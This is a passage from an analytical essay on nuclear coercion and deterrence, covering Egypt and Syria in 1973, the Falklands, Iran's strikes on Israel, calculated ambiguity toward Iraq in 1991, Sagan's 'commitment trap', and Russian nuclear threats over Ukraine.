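The Soviet Union and the United States also cared more about the outcome than nuclear-armed states usually do. Chinese troops had attacked a Soviet patrol on what Moscow regarded as its own territory, and the Americans wanted to finish a world war without invading Japan. In both cases, fighting with conventional forces looked likely to bring heavy losses, which made the nuclear threats more credible. The small size of the Soviet demand helped in China's case, but a small demand was clearly not essential, since the American demand on Japan was enormous.

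Neither Japan in 1945 nor China in 1969 had a nuclear-armed protector. Only the United States had the bomb in 1945. By 1969 the Soviet Union, China's former protector, was the country threatening it, and although Nixon's government preferred China, its officials had decided to stay neutral. In the 1950s, by contrast, American presidents who thought about bombing China had to consider how the Soviet Union would respond, and in 1956 the Soviet Union would have had to consider the American response to an attack on Britain or France.

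## States without the bomb that attacked states with it: Egypt, Argentina and Iran

The Soviet Union had no atomic bomb when it blockaded Berlin, and other states without nuclear weapons have since challenged nuclear-armed opponents. China sent troops against the Americans in Korea in 1950, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Iraq fired missiles at Israel in 1991, and Ukraine and Iran have struck nuclear-armed states in the 2020s. In *Tempting Fate*, Avey (2019) counts sixteen wars between 1945 and 2010 in which only one side had nuclear weapons, and nineteen in which neither side did.

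Egypt, Syria and Argentina chose to go to war, though Egypt and Syria wanted to recover land that Israel had occupied. Ukraine and Iran were hitting back at states that had already attacked them or their officials. A government already under attack has less to lose by fighting than one at peace, so its defiance is weaker evidence of how it views nuclear weapons.

### Avey's theory

Avey starts with what a state would gain and lose by using nuclear weapons. It could destroy massed troops or buried targets quickly, and perhaps avoid defeat. But it might also ruin the land it was fighting for, spread fallout over its own troops or its allies, bring other powers into the war, and persuade more countries to build the bomb. A strike small enough to avoid these consequences might achieve little and make the weapon look ineffective.

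A nuclear-armed state would probably accept the consequences of using its weapons to prevent conquest, but not to avoid a minor defeat. A challenger without nuclear weapons can therefore make a nuclear response unlikely by keeping the danger to its opponent small. It can attack somewhere isolated, stop at an obvious place, and stay away from its opponent's homeland, government and nuclear forces. It can also give its opponent more to lose from using nuclear weapons by involving outside powers or threatening to retaliate with chemical weapons. Avey calls this a gamble because the challenger has to guess how much its opponent will tolerate before using nuclear weapons.

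Militarily weak states therefore have more freedom to fight nuclear-armed opponents than strong ones do. A strong army threatens its opponent's survival simply by advancing, so its government has to be more careful. Avey predicts that wars under a nuclear monopoly will mostly occur when the nuclear-armed state also has much stronger conventional forces. The nuclear taboo alone would not produce this pattern, since it should protect strong and weak challengers alike.

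### Egypt and Syria, October 1973

Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967. Anwar Sadat, who became Egypt's president in 1970, came to believe that the United States would not press Israel to return the Sinai unless fighting forced it to. He told Soviet officials in March 1971 that he needed to gain only ten centimeters of land east of the Suez Canal.

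Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, but Egyptian leaders knew about them. Avey gives an estimate of about fifteen warheads in 1973, each roughly as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Sadat's predecessor, Gamal Abdel Nasser, told the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi in 1969 that Israel probably had nuclear weapons, and *The New York Times* reported in 1970 that Washington assumed Israel had a bomb or the parts for one. In May 1973 Sadat's national security adviser, Hafiz Ismail, complained to Kissinger that Israel was getting technical data on nuclear weapons from the United States. Egypt was extremely vulnerable because most of its people lived along the Nile. A 1964 State Department report warned that one well-placed nuclear device could send a wall of water 400 feet high down the valley.

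Sadat planned to cross the canal, take a strip six to ten miles deep, and dig in, protected by anti-aircraft missiles. He told the Syrian president, Hafez al-Assad, that Egypt would go on to seize the mountain passes farther east and then the whole Sinai, but this was a ruse to keep Syria in the war. On October 6 and 7, 90,000 Egyptian soldiers and 850 tanks crossed the canal. Planners had expected at least 10,000 casualties in the crossing, but Egypt suffered 208.

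Early in the war Sadat sent word to Kissinger that Egypt did not intend to "deepen the engagements or widen the confrontation". He expected Kissinger to pass this on to Israel, and Ismail later said the message was meant to protect Egypt's crowded cities. Kissinger believed it and predicted that Sadat would cross the canal and "just sit there".

An Egyptian military official later recalled "some gambling that Israel would not go nuclear unless we crossed their borders". He added that Egypt neither planned to cross them nor was able to. Egyptian and Syrian leaders also expected the United States and the Soviet Union to stop Israel from using nuclear weapons. Egypt also had chemical weapons, and Sadat had said in 1970 that it kept biological ones in refrigerators, though Avey doubts that the biological program was substantial.

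Syria's aims were also limited. Its army was to retake the Golan Heights and go no farther without new orders. On October 7 its forces halted with daylight left and little opposition in front of them. The scholar Murhaf Jouejati, who spoke with Syrian officials, says they stopped partly to show Israel that they would not advance farther. The military historian Martin van Creveld suggested that Israel might have hinted at nuclear weapons to Damascus, but he was speculating, and the order to stop at the Golan predated the war.

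Sadat went beyond his own limit. When Israel concentrated its forces against Syria and Assad appealed for help, Sadat ordered an advance toward the passes on October 14. His generals objected that their troops would leave the cover of the anti-aircraft missiles. The attack failed with heavy losses, and Israeli forces crossed the canal and surrounded an Egyptian army. Sadat still got the American involvement he wanted, and Egypt recovered the Sinai under the 1979 peace treaty.

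The advance may also have been riskier than Egyptian leaders realized. Egyptian generals thought that Israel would consider nuclear weapons only if Egyptian forces threatened its 1967 borders. William Quandt, then on the US National Security Council staff, later wrote that Israel might conceivably have made a nuclear threat if Egyptian troops had broken through at the passes, which are much closer to the canal than to Israel.

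Egypt is a hard case for Avey's prediction that strong challengers will hold back, because a common index of national power rates it as more than twice as powerful as Israel. He argues that the index is misleading because Israel's income per person was nearly twelve times Egypt's, its fully mobilized army was about as large, and Egyptian planners expected to lose any battle of movement in the open desert. His correction is convincing, but Egypt fits the theory only after he replaces the usual measure with a better one.

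### Israel's nuclear preparations

By midday on October 7, Syrian forces held more than half of the Golan Heights and were a few kilometers from Israeli towns in the Galilee. Israel's reserves were still mobilizing. Moshe Dayan, the defense minister, visited the front and began to talk about the fall of the "Third Temple", meaning the state of Israel.

*Time* reported in 1976 that Israel had assembled thirteen atomic bombs during the 1973 war. In 1991 the journalist Seymour Hersh wrote that Israel had also armed its missiles and aircraft and used them to blackmail the United States into sending weapons. Colby, Cohen and colleagues (2013), in *The Israeli “Nuclear Alert” of 1973*, checked these stories against American archives and interviewed officials from the time. They concluded that Israel probably took some steps to ready its nuclear weapons or delivery forces, but as a precaution and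 not as a signal to anyone. American officials very likely noticed, but it made no significant difference to what they did. Quandt remembered learning that Israel had put its Jericho missiles on alert, but said that Washington decided on a full-scale airlift on October 13 mainly because the Soviet Union was already flying supplies to its own allies.

Colby and colleagues also think it likely that on about October 7 Dayan suggested preparing for a possible nuclear demonstration, an explosion to frighten the attackers, and that Prime Minister Golda Meir and the other ministers present turned him down. One source is a videotaped interview with Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to one of those ministers, which the historian Avner Cohen released shortly before the war's fortieth anniversary.

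Raz (2022) disputes even the cautious version, complaining that accounts of the affair usually rest on rumor and cite no sources. The summary of his article, INSS's *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair*, denies that Israel manipulated its nuclear arsenal or put nuclear warheads on its Jericho missiles. It also says there was minimal chance that anyone could have done so without approval from the top, whereas Colby and colleagues think Dayan might have taken some minor steps on his own. Israel still discourages its officials from discussing the subject, so the disagreement is unlikely to be settled soon.

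Later in the war, around October 17, Israel feared that Soviet-made Scud missiles in Egypt might have nuclear warheads. The Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, reportedly had a missile battery deployed without camouflage so that Soviet satellites would see it.

If Dayan did propose a demonstration, he did so on the second day of the war, when no Arab army had crossed Israel's 1967 borders or had orders to. Israeli leaders did not clearly know how limited the Arab plans were, and Sadat's restraint could reassure them only if they recognized it. In the first two days they had lost much of their confidence in their own forecasts. Meir's refusal may have mattered as much as the design of Sadat's campaign.

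### Argentina and the Falkland Islands, 1982

Britain had held the Falklands since 1833, and Argentina claimed them as the Malvinas. In December 1981 Argentina's ruling junta, three officers led by President Leopoldo Galtieri, decided to invade, largely to distract the public from problems at home. They did not expect Britain to fight. Argentine diplomats predicted that Britain would impose sanctions and break off relations. Britain had also decided to withdraw HMS *Endurance*, its only regular naval presence in the area. Galtieri hoped that the United States would stay neutral.

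Argentine forces took the Falkland Islands on April 2, 1982, without killing anyone on the British side. The junta planned to leave a garrison of 500 to 700 men and negotiate. As late as March it had no plan for defending the islands, because it did not think it would need one. Since the junta did not expect a war, it had little reason to think about a nuclear one, so the invasion itself is almost no evidence of how Argentina viewed British nuclear weapons.

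The junta's behavior after Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher sent a naval task force is more informative. In interviews that Avey cites, former officials later said the junta had considered whether Britain might use nuclear weapons if it began to lose. They believed the United States and the Soviet Union would prevent it. Argentina could also point to world opinion. On May 28 the head of its atomic energy commission, Carlos Castro Madero, said publicly that he did not think a country with nuclear arms would use them against one without.

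The British ships carried nuclear depth bombs for attacking submarines, which the Navy wanted in case of a war with the Soviet Union. According to a government file described by the investigative website Declassified UK, the Foreign Office wanted the Navy to unload them before the ships went south. The Ministry of Defence replied that British warships would be much weaker without them if a Soviet crisis broke out at the same time. Unloading them at Ascension Island, on the way to the Falklands, would also have delayed the fleet and would not have stayed secret.

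Instead, the Navy moved the weapons from its frigates and destroyers to its two aircraft carriers, which could protect them better. By mid-May there were 18 on HMS *Hermes*, 12 on HMS *Invincible* and one on the supply ship *Regent*. According to a letter in *Falkland Islands* from Cooper, the ministry's top official, these weapons included two surveillance rounds, which contained no nuclear material and which the Navy used to measure wear.

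British officials saw these weapons mainly as a potential embarrassment. A minute of April 6 recorded "huge concern" that the Navy might lose or damage one and that the public would find out. Officials estimated that material from a damaged weapon could cause up to fifty cancer deaths, and they worried that Argentina might recover nuclear technology from a wreck. Thatcher insisted that no ship carrying nuclear weapons enter the islands' territorial waters, because a treaty had made Latin America a nuclear-free zone.

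The British government refused to say whether the ships carried nuclear weapons. According to a British telegram summarized in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands*, the American press reported that they did and that the commander had authority to use them. Argentine leaders could therefore have known about the weapons, but Britain did not connect them to any demand.

Britain demanded that Argentina withdraw, but a nuclear attack could hardly have achieved its aims. An attack on the islands would have endangered the British residents the task force was sent to free, and an attack on the mainland would have killed Argentine civilians over a remote territory whose people did not even have full British citizenship. Perkovich reports Sechser and Fuhrmann's general argument that a target that has resisted a believable conventional threat is unlikely to give in to a less believable nuclear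 one.

The junta had reasons to resist the conventional threat too. The islands were nearly 8,000 miles from Britain and about 400 from Argentina, and the coming southern winter would make British operations impossible. Galtieri had invaded to win popularity, so he could not easily leave under British orders. British troops landed on May 21, and the Argentine garrison surrendered on June 14.

As Avey would expect, the war never threatened Britain's own territory or government. It is less clear that Argentina deliberately stayed below the point of nuclear use. Argentine pilots tried to hit the carriers, which held nearly all of the task force's nuclear weapons. Michael Quinlan, a former Ministry of Defence official, recalled Thatcher telling him that she would have been willing to consider nuclear use if Britain had lost a carrier. Lawrence Freedman, the war's official historian, found no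 record that the government considered nuclear use, though he adds that people dismissed tactical use less readily than strategic use.

### Iran's attacks on Israel since 2024

For decades Iran fought Israel mainly through allies such as Hezbollah in Lebanon. It first attacked Israel from its own territory in April 2024, firing about 300 drones and missiles after an Israeli strike on its diplomatic compound in Damascus killed several senior officers. Iran's mission to the United Nations then said the matter could be considered closed. On October 1, 2024, Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles after Israel killed the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah and, in Tehran, the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh. In June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities and military commanders, and Iran fired more than 500 missiles during the twelve-day war that followed.

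The United States and Israel began a joint campaign against Iran in February 2026. Kritik Bakis' essay *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (June 2026) describes how the campaign killed Iranian leaders and leveled military infrastructure, while Iran fired missiles and drones at Israeli cities. In March Iran targeted the reactor at Dimona, which produces plutonium for Israel's nuclear weapons. In its official comments on the attack, Israel said nothing that sounded like a nuclear threat.

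All of these attacks were retaliation, but Iran had more choice in 2024 than it did later. In 2024 it could have responded through its allies, as it had before, or accepted the loss. In 2025 and 2026 Israeli aircraft were already bombing the country, and holding back might not have stopped them.

Iran's attacks fit Avey's theory in some ways. Iran could not invade Israel, which lies hundreds of miles away, and Israeli missile defenses limited the damage. Israel could also hit Iran very hard with conventional weapons, so it had little to gain from nuclear ones. The strike on Dimona fits less well, since Avey expects states without the bomb to avoid attacking an opponent's nuclear forces. But damaging a reactor would not have destroyed Israel's existing weapons, so the strike gave Israel much less reason to use them than an attack on its missile bases would have. Without Iranian records, nobody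 outside the government can tell whether its leaders reasoned this way, trusted the nuclear taboo, or thought they had little left to lose.

### Did nuclear weapons limit the attackers' aims?

Iran's attacks on Israel show that Iran thought a nuclear response to those particular attacks was unlikely. They do not support the broader conclusion that Kritik Bakis draws from cases like these, that nuclear deterrence "is not working" and that Israel's opponents have no reason to take notice of its nuclear weapons. If Israel had no nuclear weapons, Iran might have attacked in the same way or attempted much more.

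The best evidence that nuclear weapons limited a war comes from Egypt. Sadat reportedly told the Israeli defense minister Ezer Weizman in 1977 that he had never intended to go deeper into the Sinai because "he knew what Israel had". But he said this four years after the 1973 war, while seeking peace with Israel. Colby and colleagues think it reasonable to believe that Israel's arsenal helped limit his aims, but they think he probably gave it little attention while planning, since Israel's conventional forces and possible American intervention worried him more. The Israeli scholar Yair Evron doubts that it mattered even that much, because Sadat never expected to get beyond the Sinai passes. Avey concedes that Egypt was too weak to do much more than it did, and that particular decisions are hard to trace to nuclear weapons without Egyptian documents.

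In Argentina the clearest effect came after the Falklands War. Julio Carasales, a former senior diplomat, wrote that the fear of British nuclear weapons had put Argentine forces at a disadvantage, and that the defeat made some Argentines, for the only time in the country's history, want it to have such weapons.

The wars that happened are also a poor guide to the number of wars that nuclear weapons prevented. Avey studies only disputes in which a state without the bomb had already decided to challenge or resist a nuclear-armed opponent. A government that considered attacking but decided against it for fear of nuclear retaliation would not appear among his cases.

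## Deliberately vague threats to Iraq, 1990–1991

Iraq, another state without nuclear weapons, fought nuclear-armed opponents over Kuwait in 1991, and its leaders left unusually full records of their views on the nuclear danger. American forces captured tapes and minutes of Saddam Hussein's meetings after invading Iraq in 2003, and Avey uses them in *Iraq versus the United States*, a chapter of *Tempting Fate*.

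### Iraq's refusal to leave Kuwait

Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, and controlled the country within two days. Iraq owed its neighbors at least $80 billion after its war with Iran, and low oil prices were cutting its income. Saddam believed that Kuwait and the United States were conspiring to bring down his government. He expected some American reaction, and a week before the invasion he told the American ambassador, April Glaspie, that the United States could "hurt Iraq deeply". The United States had made no specific threat to deter him.

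The United States then gathered a coalition that included two other nuclear-armed states, Britain and France. On November 29, the UN Security Council authorized the coalition to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left Kuwait by January 15, 1991. Iraq stayed, and the coalition started bombing. On January 18, Bush (1991) told Congress in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the Persian Gulf Conflict* that peaceful means "had not and would not compel" Iraq to withdraw. Perkovich lists the demand for withdrawal among the failed threats in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data.

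Saddam doubted that leaving Kuwait would make him any safer. In October he told a Soviet envoy that any flexibility would invite more blackmail, and the day before the deadline he told Yemeni officials, "We have no guarantees if we withdraw." A month of bombing changed his mind. On February 22 his foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, agreed in Moscow to an unconditional withdrawal, but Bush insisted that Iraq complete it within 48 hours. By postwar estimates, Iraq would have had to abandon half its tanks, armored carriers and artillery. Saddam needed that army to stay in power, so he refused, and coalition ground troops drove it out of Kuwait.

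To deter Iraq from fighting the war in certain ways, the United States hinted that it might use nuclear weapons. It had not threatened to use them if Iraq stayed in Kuwait, and it had enough conventional forces to expel the Iraqis.

### The letter Aziz would not take

Secretary of State James Baker met Aziz in Geneva on January 9, 1991, with a letter from Bush to Saddam. Aziz refused to take it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Eases Up on Timing for a Full Pullout*, he complained that it did not address Saddam with proper respect. Bush told reporters in *The President's News Conference on the Persian Gulf Crisis* (1991) that the Iraqi ambassador in Washington had refused it too. The press then published large parts of an earlier version, and on January 12 the White House released the final text in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on President Bush's Letter to President Saddam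 Hussein of Iraq* (1991).

Bush told Saddam not to use chemical or biological weapons, destroy Kuwait's oil fields, or carry out terrorist attacks on any member of the coalition. If Iraq did any of these things, he warned, the American people would demand "the strongest possible response", and Saddam and his country would pay "a terrible price". Bush did not mention nuclear weapons or distinguish between the three acts, so Saddam could not tell whether burning an oil well would bring the same response as gassing an American division.

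Baker later called this approach "calculated ambiguity", meaning that the United States deliberately left Iraq unsure whether it would use nuclear weapons. In *The Commitment Trap* (2000), the political scientist Scott Sagan notes that Baker was much clearer in Geneva about the non-nuclear part of the threat. Baker told Aziz that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the United States would aim to eliminate the Iraqi regime as well as free Kuwait. On nuclear weapons, he said only that Americans would demand vengeance and "have the means to exact it". Baker wrote in his memoirs that he had deliberately left the impression that tactical nuclear retaliation was possible.

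Other officials found it hard to stay vague. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition forces, had secretly proposed telling Baghdad outright that the United States would answer chemical weapons with nuclear ones. Washington did not do so, but on January 30 Schwarzkopf told reporters that the rules of the campaign would probably change if Saddam used weapons of mass destruction. A Marine general promised "something terrible" and later admitted that he had made it up. Vice President Dan Quayle weakened the threat by saying he could not imagine Bush using nuclear weapons, then quickly added that no option was ever ruled out. In October 1990, military officials had told the *Los Angeles Times* that the United States had no plans to use nuclear weapons if Iraq attacked with chemical ones.

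### What Bush had decided in private

Those military officials were right. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wrote in their memoir that nobody at a Camp David meeting on December 24 had proposed using nuclear weapons. Bush rejected the idea even as retaliation for a chemical or biological attack. Baker gives the same account in his memoir, adding that there was "obviously no reason to inform the Iraqis of this".

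The memoirs differ on whether the United States made a nuclear threat at all. Bush and Scowcroft say they deliberately avoided even unspoken threats, because it is bad practice to threaten what one does not intend to do. Baker says he made such a threat in Geneva.

The Pentagon did some nuclear planning. Defense Secretary Richard Cheney asked how many tactical nuclear weapons it would take to destroy a division of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, and analysts reportedly answered seventeen. Cheney later explained that he wanted to know what carrying out the threat would involve. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recalled dismissing the subject by saying "we're not going to let that genie loose".

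The White House's *National Security Directive 54* (1991), dated January 15 and kept secret until 1997, recorded the penalty Bush had actually chosen. In it, he authorized an attack with conventional forces. If Iraq used chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, supported terrorism against the coalition, or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields, replacing Iraq's leadership would become "an explicit objective" of the United States. He also left open further, unspecified punishment.

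### What Iraq did

Iraq carried out two of the three acts that Bush's letter warned against. It also fired missiles at Israel, which the letter did not cover because Israel was not in the coalition.

| Act | In Bush's letter? | What Iraq did |
|---|---|---|
| Using chemical or biological weapons | Yes | Used none |
| Destroying Kuwait's oil fields | Yes | Set fires throughout the fields |
| Terrorism against the coalition | Yes | Saddam ordered attacks on American targets |
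| Firing missiles at Israel | No | Fired 43, all with conventional warheads |

The count of 43 missiles comes from *Deterrence during the Gulf War of 1991*, a conference paper based on the captured records. Saddam had threatened, according to its abstract, to use weapons of mass destruction against Israel if the coalition attacked him, but he did not carry out that threat either.

Bush's letter threatened the same penalty for chemical attacks and for destroying the oil fields, but Iraq still set the fields on fire. Anyone who credits the letter with preventing chemical attacks has to explain why it did not also protect the oil fields. Iraqi leaders may have thought nuclear retaliation was plausible for poison gas but absurd for oil fires. If so, they relied on their own sense of proportion, and Bush's wording made little difference.

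Iraq's leaders also wanted to set oil fires more than they wanted to use chemical weapons. Saddam expected the smoke to hamper coalition aircraft, and on January 13 he told an aide that officers could decide when to blow up oil installations "according to the situation". He probably reserved the decision to use chemical weapons on the battlefield for himself. His commanders began destroying the oil fields after coalition incursions on February 21 and 22.

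The fires met Bush's condition for making Saddam's removal a war aim, but he ended the war a few days later with Saddam still in power. He did, however, cite the fires as evidence of Iraq's bad faith when he refused to give it more time to withdraw.

### What Iraqi leaders believed about the bomb

Several senior Iraqis later said the nuclear threat had worked. Wafiq al-Samarrai, a former head of military intelligence who later left Iraq, said he and others had told Saddam that the Americans would answer chemical weapons with nuclear ones. In 1995 UN inspectors forced Iraqi officials, including Aziz, to admit that Iraq had built biological warheads for its missiles. The officials said Bush's warning had deterred Iraq from using them.

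Sagan distrusts this testimony, partly because by 1995 Saddam could win sympathy abroad by posing as a victim of nuclear threats. Saying he had spared the Iraqi people a nuclear attack also sounded better at home than saying he had feared for his own position. Saddam himself recalled a less specific threat, which conventional bombing could also have carried out. According to the National Security Archive, he told FBI interrogators that Baker had threatened to take Iraq "back to the pre-industrial stage" if it did not meet American conditions.

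The captured records of Iraqi leaders' meetings are more useful because the leaders were not trying to persuade foreigners. At a meeting in November 1990, Aziz warned that using chemical weapons would give the Americans "an excuse for a nuclear attack". Baker did not hint at nuclear weapons until two months later, so Aziz cannot have got the idea from him. Avey concludes that Iraqi leaders had set their own limits before Washington tried to impose any.

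Earlier American remarks may still have influenced Iraqi leaders. A draft speech for Saddam, dated August 12, discusses a comment by "Samuel Nan", probably Senator Sam Nunn, that the United States would not rule out tactical nuclear weapons if Iraq used chemical ones. The draft gives three reasons why Washington might hold back. Using nuclear weapons first would lose the United States international influence, a consequence scholars associate with the nuclear taboo. It would also contaminate one of the world's largest oil fields, and Iraq could retaliate against American forces or Israel with its own unconventional weapons.

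Iraqi leaders took the danger of a nuclear attack seriously enough to prepare for it. In October a committee studied what a 20-kiloton bomb would do to Baghdad, and in December the authorities held a large evacuation drill in one of the city's suburbs. The Republican Guard spread out its units because its commander thought there were nuclear-armed Pershing missiles in Saudi Arabia, although there is no evidence of this. By December 29 officials were complaining that civil defense lessons were frightening people, and Saddam suggested that city dwellers simply make friends with someone in the countryside.

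The same fear could have made the threat less effective. David Palkki, then deputy director of the American center that held the records, argued in a talk summarized in the Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010) that Saddam believed a nuclear attack was possible even if Iraq did not use its unconventional weapons. This belief raises *q* in the first section's calculation, the chance of attack after compliance, which weakens the incentive to comply. But judging by his warning, Aziz thought *p*, the chance of nuclear attack if Iraq used chemical weapons, was higher still.

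The Iraqis also risked nuclear attack with their war strategy, which they hoped would inflict enough casualties to make Washington negotiate. Saddam kept to it even though Izzat al-Duri, one of his closest colleagues, warned in October that the Americans might use nuclear bombs on two or three cities if the war dragged on for six or seven months.

### Other explanations for Iraq's restraint

Baker's threat to remove the regime was more explicit than his nuclear hint, and Bush really had approved it. Palkki thinks the threat mattered less than many people suppose, because Saddam believed Washington had been trying to overthrow him since the late 1970s. But Saddam may still have wanted to avoid giving Washington a reason to send an army to Baghdad.

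Practical obstacles are a weaker explanation for why Iraq did not use its chemical and biological weapons. In January 1991 Hussein Kamel, who ran Iraq's unconventional weapons programs, told Saddam that all of these weapons were ready. Iraqi missiles reached Israel and Saudi Arabia, so Iraq could probably have delivered some of the weapons. Coalition air attacks may have made chemical weapons harder to use on the battlefield, but that cannot explain why Iraq put conventional warheads on the missiles it fired at Israel.

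Israel had its own means of retaliation, and Cheney said on television that Israel might respond to chemical weapons with unconventional ones. Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, tested several explanations for Iraq's restraint toward Israel against the captured records and found that American and Israeli deterrence played only a minimal role. This finding is hard to reconcile with Aziz's remark in November, though Aziz was talking about the Americans rather than about attacks on Israel.

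Saddam's orders best fit the explanation that he was saving the weapons as a deterrent. In mid-January he told his advisers that Iraq would fire conventional missiles at Israel and would use "the other warheads" only in return for similar ones. His missile commander had orders to use chemical and biological weapons if told to, or if Iraq suffered a massive strike. *Why Saddam never used chemical arms* (Buch and Sagan, 2013) describes the weapons as a final trump card, meant to prevent both a nuclear attack and a march on Baghdad. Saddam had reasoned similarly during the war with Iran. In a recording quoted in *The Saddam Tapes* (Maclean's), he said that repeatedly threatening to bomb an enemy could achieve more than bombing him.

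This explanation depends on the American arsenal, since a nuclear attack was one of the things Saddam was trying to deter, but not on Bush's letter. The arsenal probably contributed to Iraq's restraint, and the deliberately vague warnings of January 1991 probably added little.

According to the CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), Saddam believed his chemical and biological weapons had deterred the coalition from advancing beyond the liberation of Kuwait. But Bush had not made overthrowing Saddam a war aim, except as a punishment, so Saddam may have credited his weapons with a limit that Bush had already chosen. American officials may have made the same mistake in thinking that their hint had stopped a chemical attack.

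### The commitment trap

Many American officials treated the Gulf War as a success for nuclear deterrence. In 1995 officers at Strategic Command, which was responsible for American nuclear forces, cited it as a reason to keep plans for nuclear retaliation against chemical or biological attacks. Sagan objects that even an effective threat can be dangerous, because it may later push a president into using nuclear weapons. He calls this the "commitment trap".

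Sagan argues that an opponent can estimate most of what makes a nuclear threat credible before anyone speaks, including the interests at stake, the likely harm from counter-retaliation, the president's general reputation, and how legitimate the world would consider a nuclear response. A threat should not change these estimates much, since a bluffing president would make the same threat. It deters by increasing the damage to the president's reputation if the opponent attacks and the president does not follow through. The prospect of that damage also gives the president a reason to use nuclear weapons if deterrence fails.

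The chance of nuclear use is the chance of a chemical attack multiplied by the chance of a nuclear response to one. A nuclear threat lowers the first but raises the second. With invented numbers, if the threat cuts the chance of a chemical attack from 10 to 5 percent but raises the chance of a nuclear response from 2 to 10 percent, chemical attacks become half as likely, while the chance of nuclear use rises from 0.2 to 0.5 percent. Whether the threat is worthwhile depends on how much worse nuclear use would be than a chemical attack. Sagan thinks nuclear use would be very bad even for the United States, because it would give other countries a strong reason to build the bomb.

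His main historical example is Kennedy in 1962. In early September Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviets put offensive missiles in Cuba. The warning was vague, but he felt bound by it when the missiles turned up. "Last month I should have said that we don't care," he told his advisers. Having warned Moscow, he thought doing nothing would now be more dangerous.

Bush, Scowcroft and Baker revealed in their memoirs that they had never intended to use nuclear weapons against Iraq, so an opponent might take the next vague threat for another bluff. A later president who believed that nuclear threats were necessary would then have to make them more explicit, which would make them harder to abandon. American officials were already making more explicit threats. In 1998 General Eugene Habiger, the head of Strategic Command, told reporters that nuclear weapons "will be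 used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction, although the official policy was still to leave this open.

Bush's conduct suggests that presidents can escape the trap. Iraq burned the oil fields after he had threatened a "terrible price," and he did not feel obliged to use nuclear weapons or even to remove Saddam. A vague threat allows this because a president can call almost any heavy bombing the "strongest possible response." But the oil fires tested Bush's resolve much less than thousands of soldiers killed by nerve gas would have.

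Sagan also worries that nuclear hints can cause the attack they are meant to prevent. A leader who fears a sudden strike on the capital may authorize officers in advance to use chemical or biological weapons. Iraqi authorities said they had given this permission to a special missile unit with 25 biological and 50 chemical warheads, to be used if a nuclear attack destroyed Baghdad. On January 28, 1991, American aircraft hit an ammunition bunker near Basra, causing an explosion so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments asked Washington whether it had been nuclear. On February 7, a British commando who saw another huge blast announced on an open radio channel that "the blokes have just nuked Kuwait". An Iraqi missile officer who had lost contact with Baghdad could have made the same mistake.

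Sagan wants the United States to threaten certain and devastating conventional retaliation instead. He accepts that this would weaken deterrence somewhat. The loss would probably be smallest for the worst attacks, such as releasing a deadly germ in a city, because an attacker would have to fear a nuclear response no matter what American officials had said beforehand.

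## Russian nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine, since 2022

Vladimir Putin has hinted at using nuclear weapons throughout his war against Ukraine, usually as vaguely as Bush did with Saddam. Russia has a nuclear monopoly over Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil in the 1990s. It has no such monopoly over the United States, Britain and France, which arm Ukraine and have nuclear weapons of their own.

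### What Russia wanted from Ukraine and from NATO

According to *Deter and Divide* (Williams, Hartigan and colleagues, 2023), Russia intended to topple Volodymyr Zelensky's government within 72 hours. When that failed, it demanded land. Both aims required compellence, but Moscow seldom, if ever, publicly told Kyiv to make a particular concession or face nuclear attack.

Russia's first aim toward NATO was to deter its members from joining the war. It also wanted to limit the weapons they sent and how Ukraine used them. This second aim mixed deterrence with compellence, since Russia warned governments against sending new kinds of weapons but also wanted them to cut existing aid. Williams and colleagues think Moscow may also have hoped the West would hold back Ukraine's counteroffensives.

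### The opening warnings, February 2022

On February 19, five days before the invasion, Putin attended a Russian strategic nuclear forces exercise that European media showed widely. In his speech on February 24, he warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they "have never seen in [their] history" (quoted in Podvig 2026, *The limits of nuclear threats*). Three days later, he put the nuclear forces on a special alert, citing Western sanctions and "aggressive statements" by NATO officials. American officials saw no change in how Russia had deployed its nuclear weapons.

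NATO did not send troops, but Minic (2025), in *Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Put to the Test by the War in Ukraine*, points out that Washington had already said it would not fight in Ukraine, so it is hard to tell how much Russia's warning added. Russia's nuclear alert did not stop the sanctions, and Minic finds that it only slowed aid. France responded in March by quietly sending two more nuclear-armed submarines to sea, which put three of its four on patrol at once.

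The UN General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to "deplore" the alert. Russian officials then denied planning to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine and pointed to their published doctrine, which allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if it threatened "the very existence of the state". Podvig argues that the war could not plausibly meet this condition, because Russia could avoid defeat by stopping the war and withdrawing its troops.

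### The annexations and the loss of Kherson, autumn 2022

In September 2022 Ukrainian forces routed the Russians in the Kharkiv region and pressed toward Kherson in the south. On September 21 Putin said Russia would use "all weapon systems available to us" to defend its territorial integrity, and added, "This is not a bluff." On September 30 he annexed four Ukrainian regions, including Kherson, though his army did not fully control any of them. Podvig reads the annexations as an attempt to make losing this land look like a threat to the Russian state. The attempt was weak because even most of Russia's allies did not recognize the new borders.

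Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, reports that American intelligence told President Joe Biden there was up to a 50 percent chance of nuclear use if Russian lines failed dramatically and control of Crimea was in doubt. On October 6 Biden spoke publicly of "the prospect of Armageddon". From October 23 Russian officials accused Ukraine of preparing a dirty bomb, a device that scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Western experts feared that Moscow was inventing a pretext for a nuclear strike.

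Western governments warned Russia publicly and privately of severe consequences, without saying what they would be. India's defense minister cautioned his Russian counterpart against nuclear use on October 26, and Chinese officials also spoke out against it. On October 27, Putin said Russia had no need to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine.

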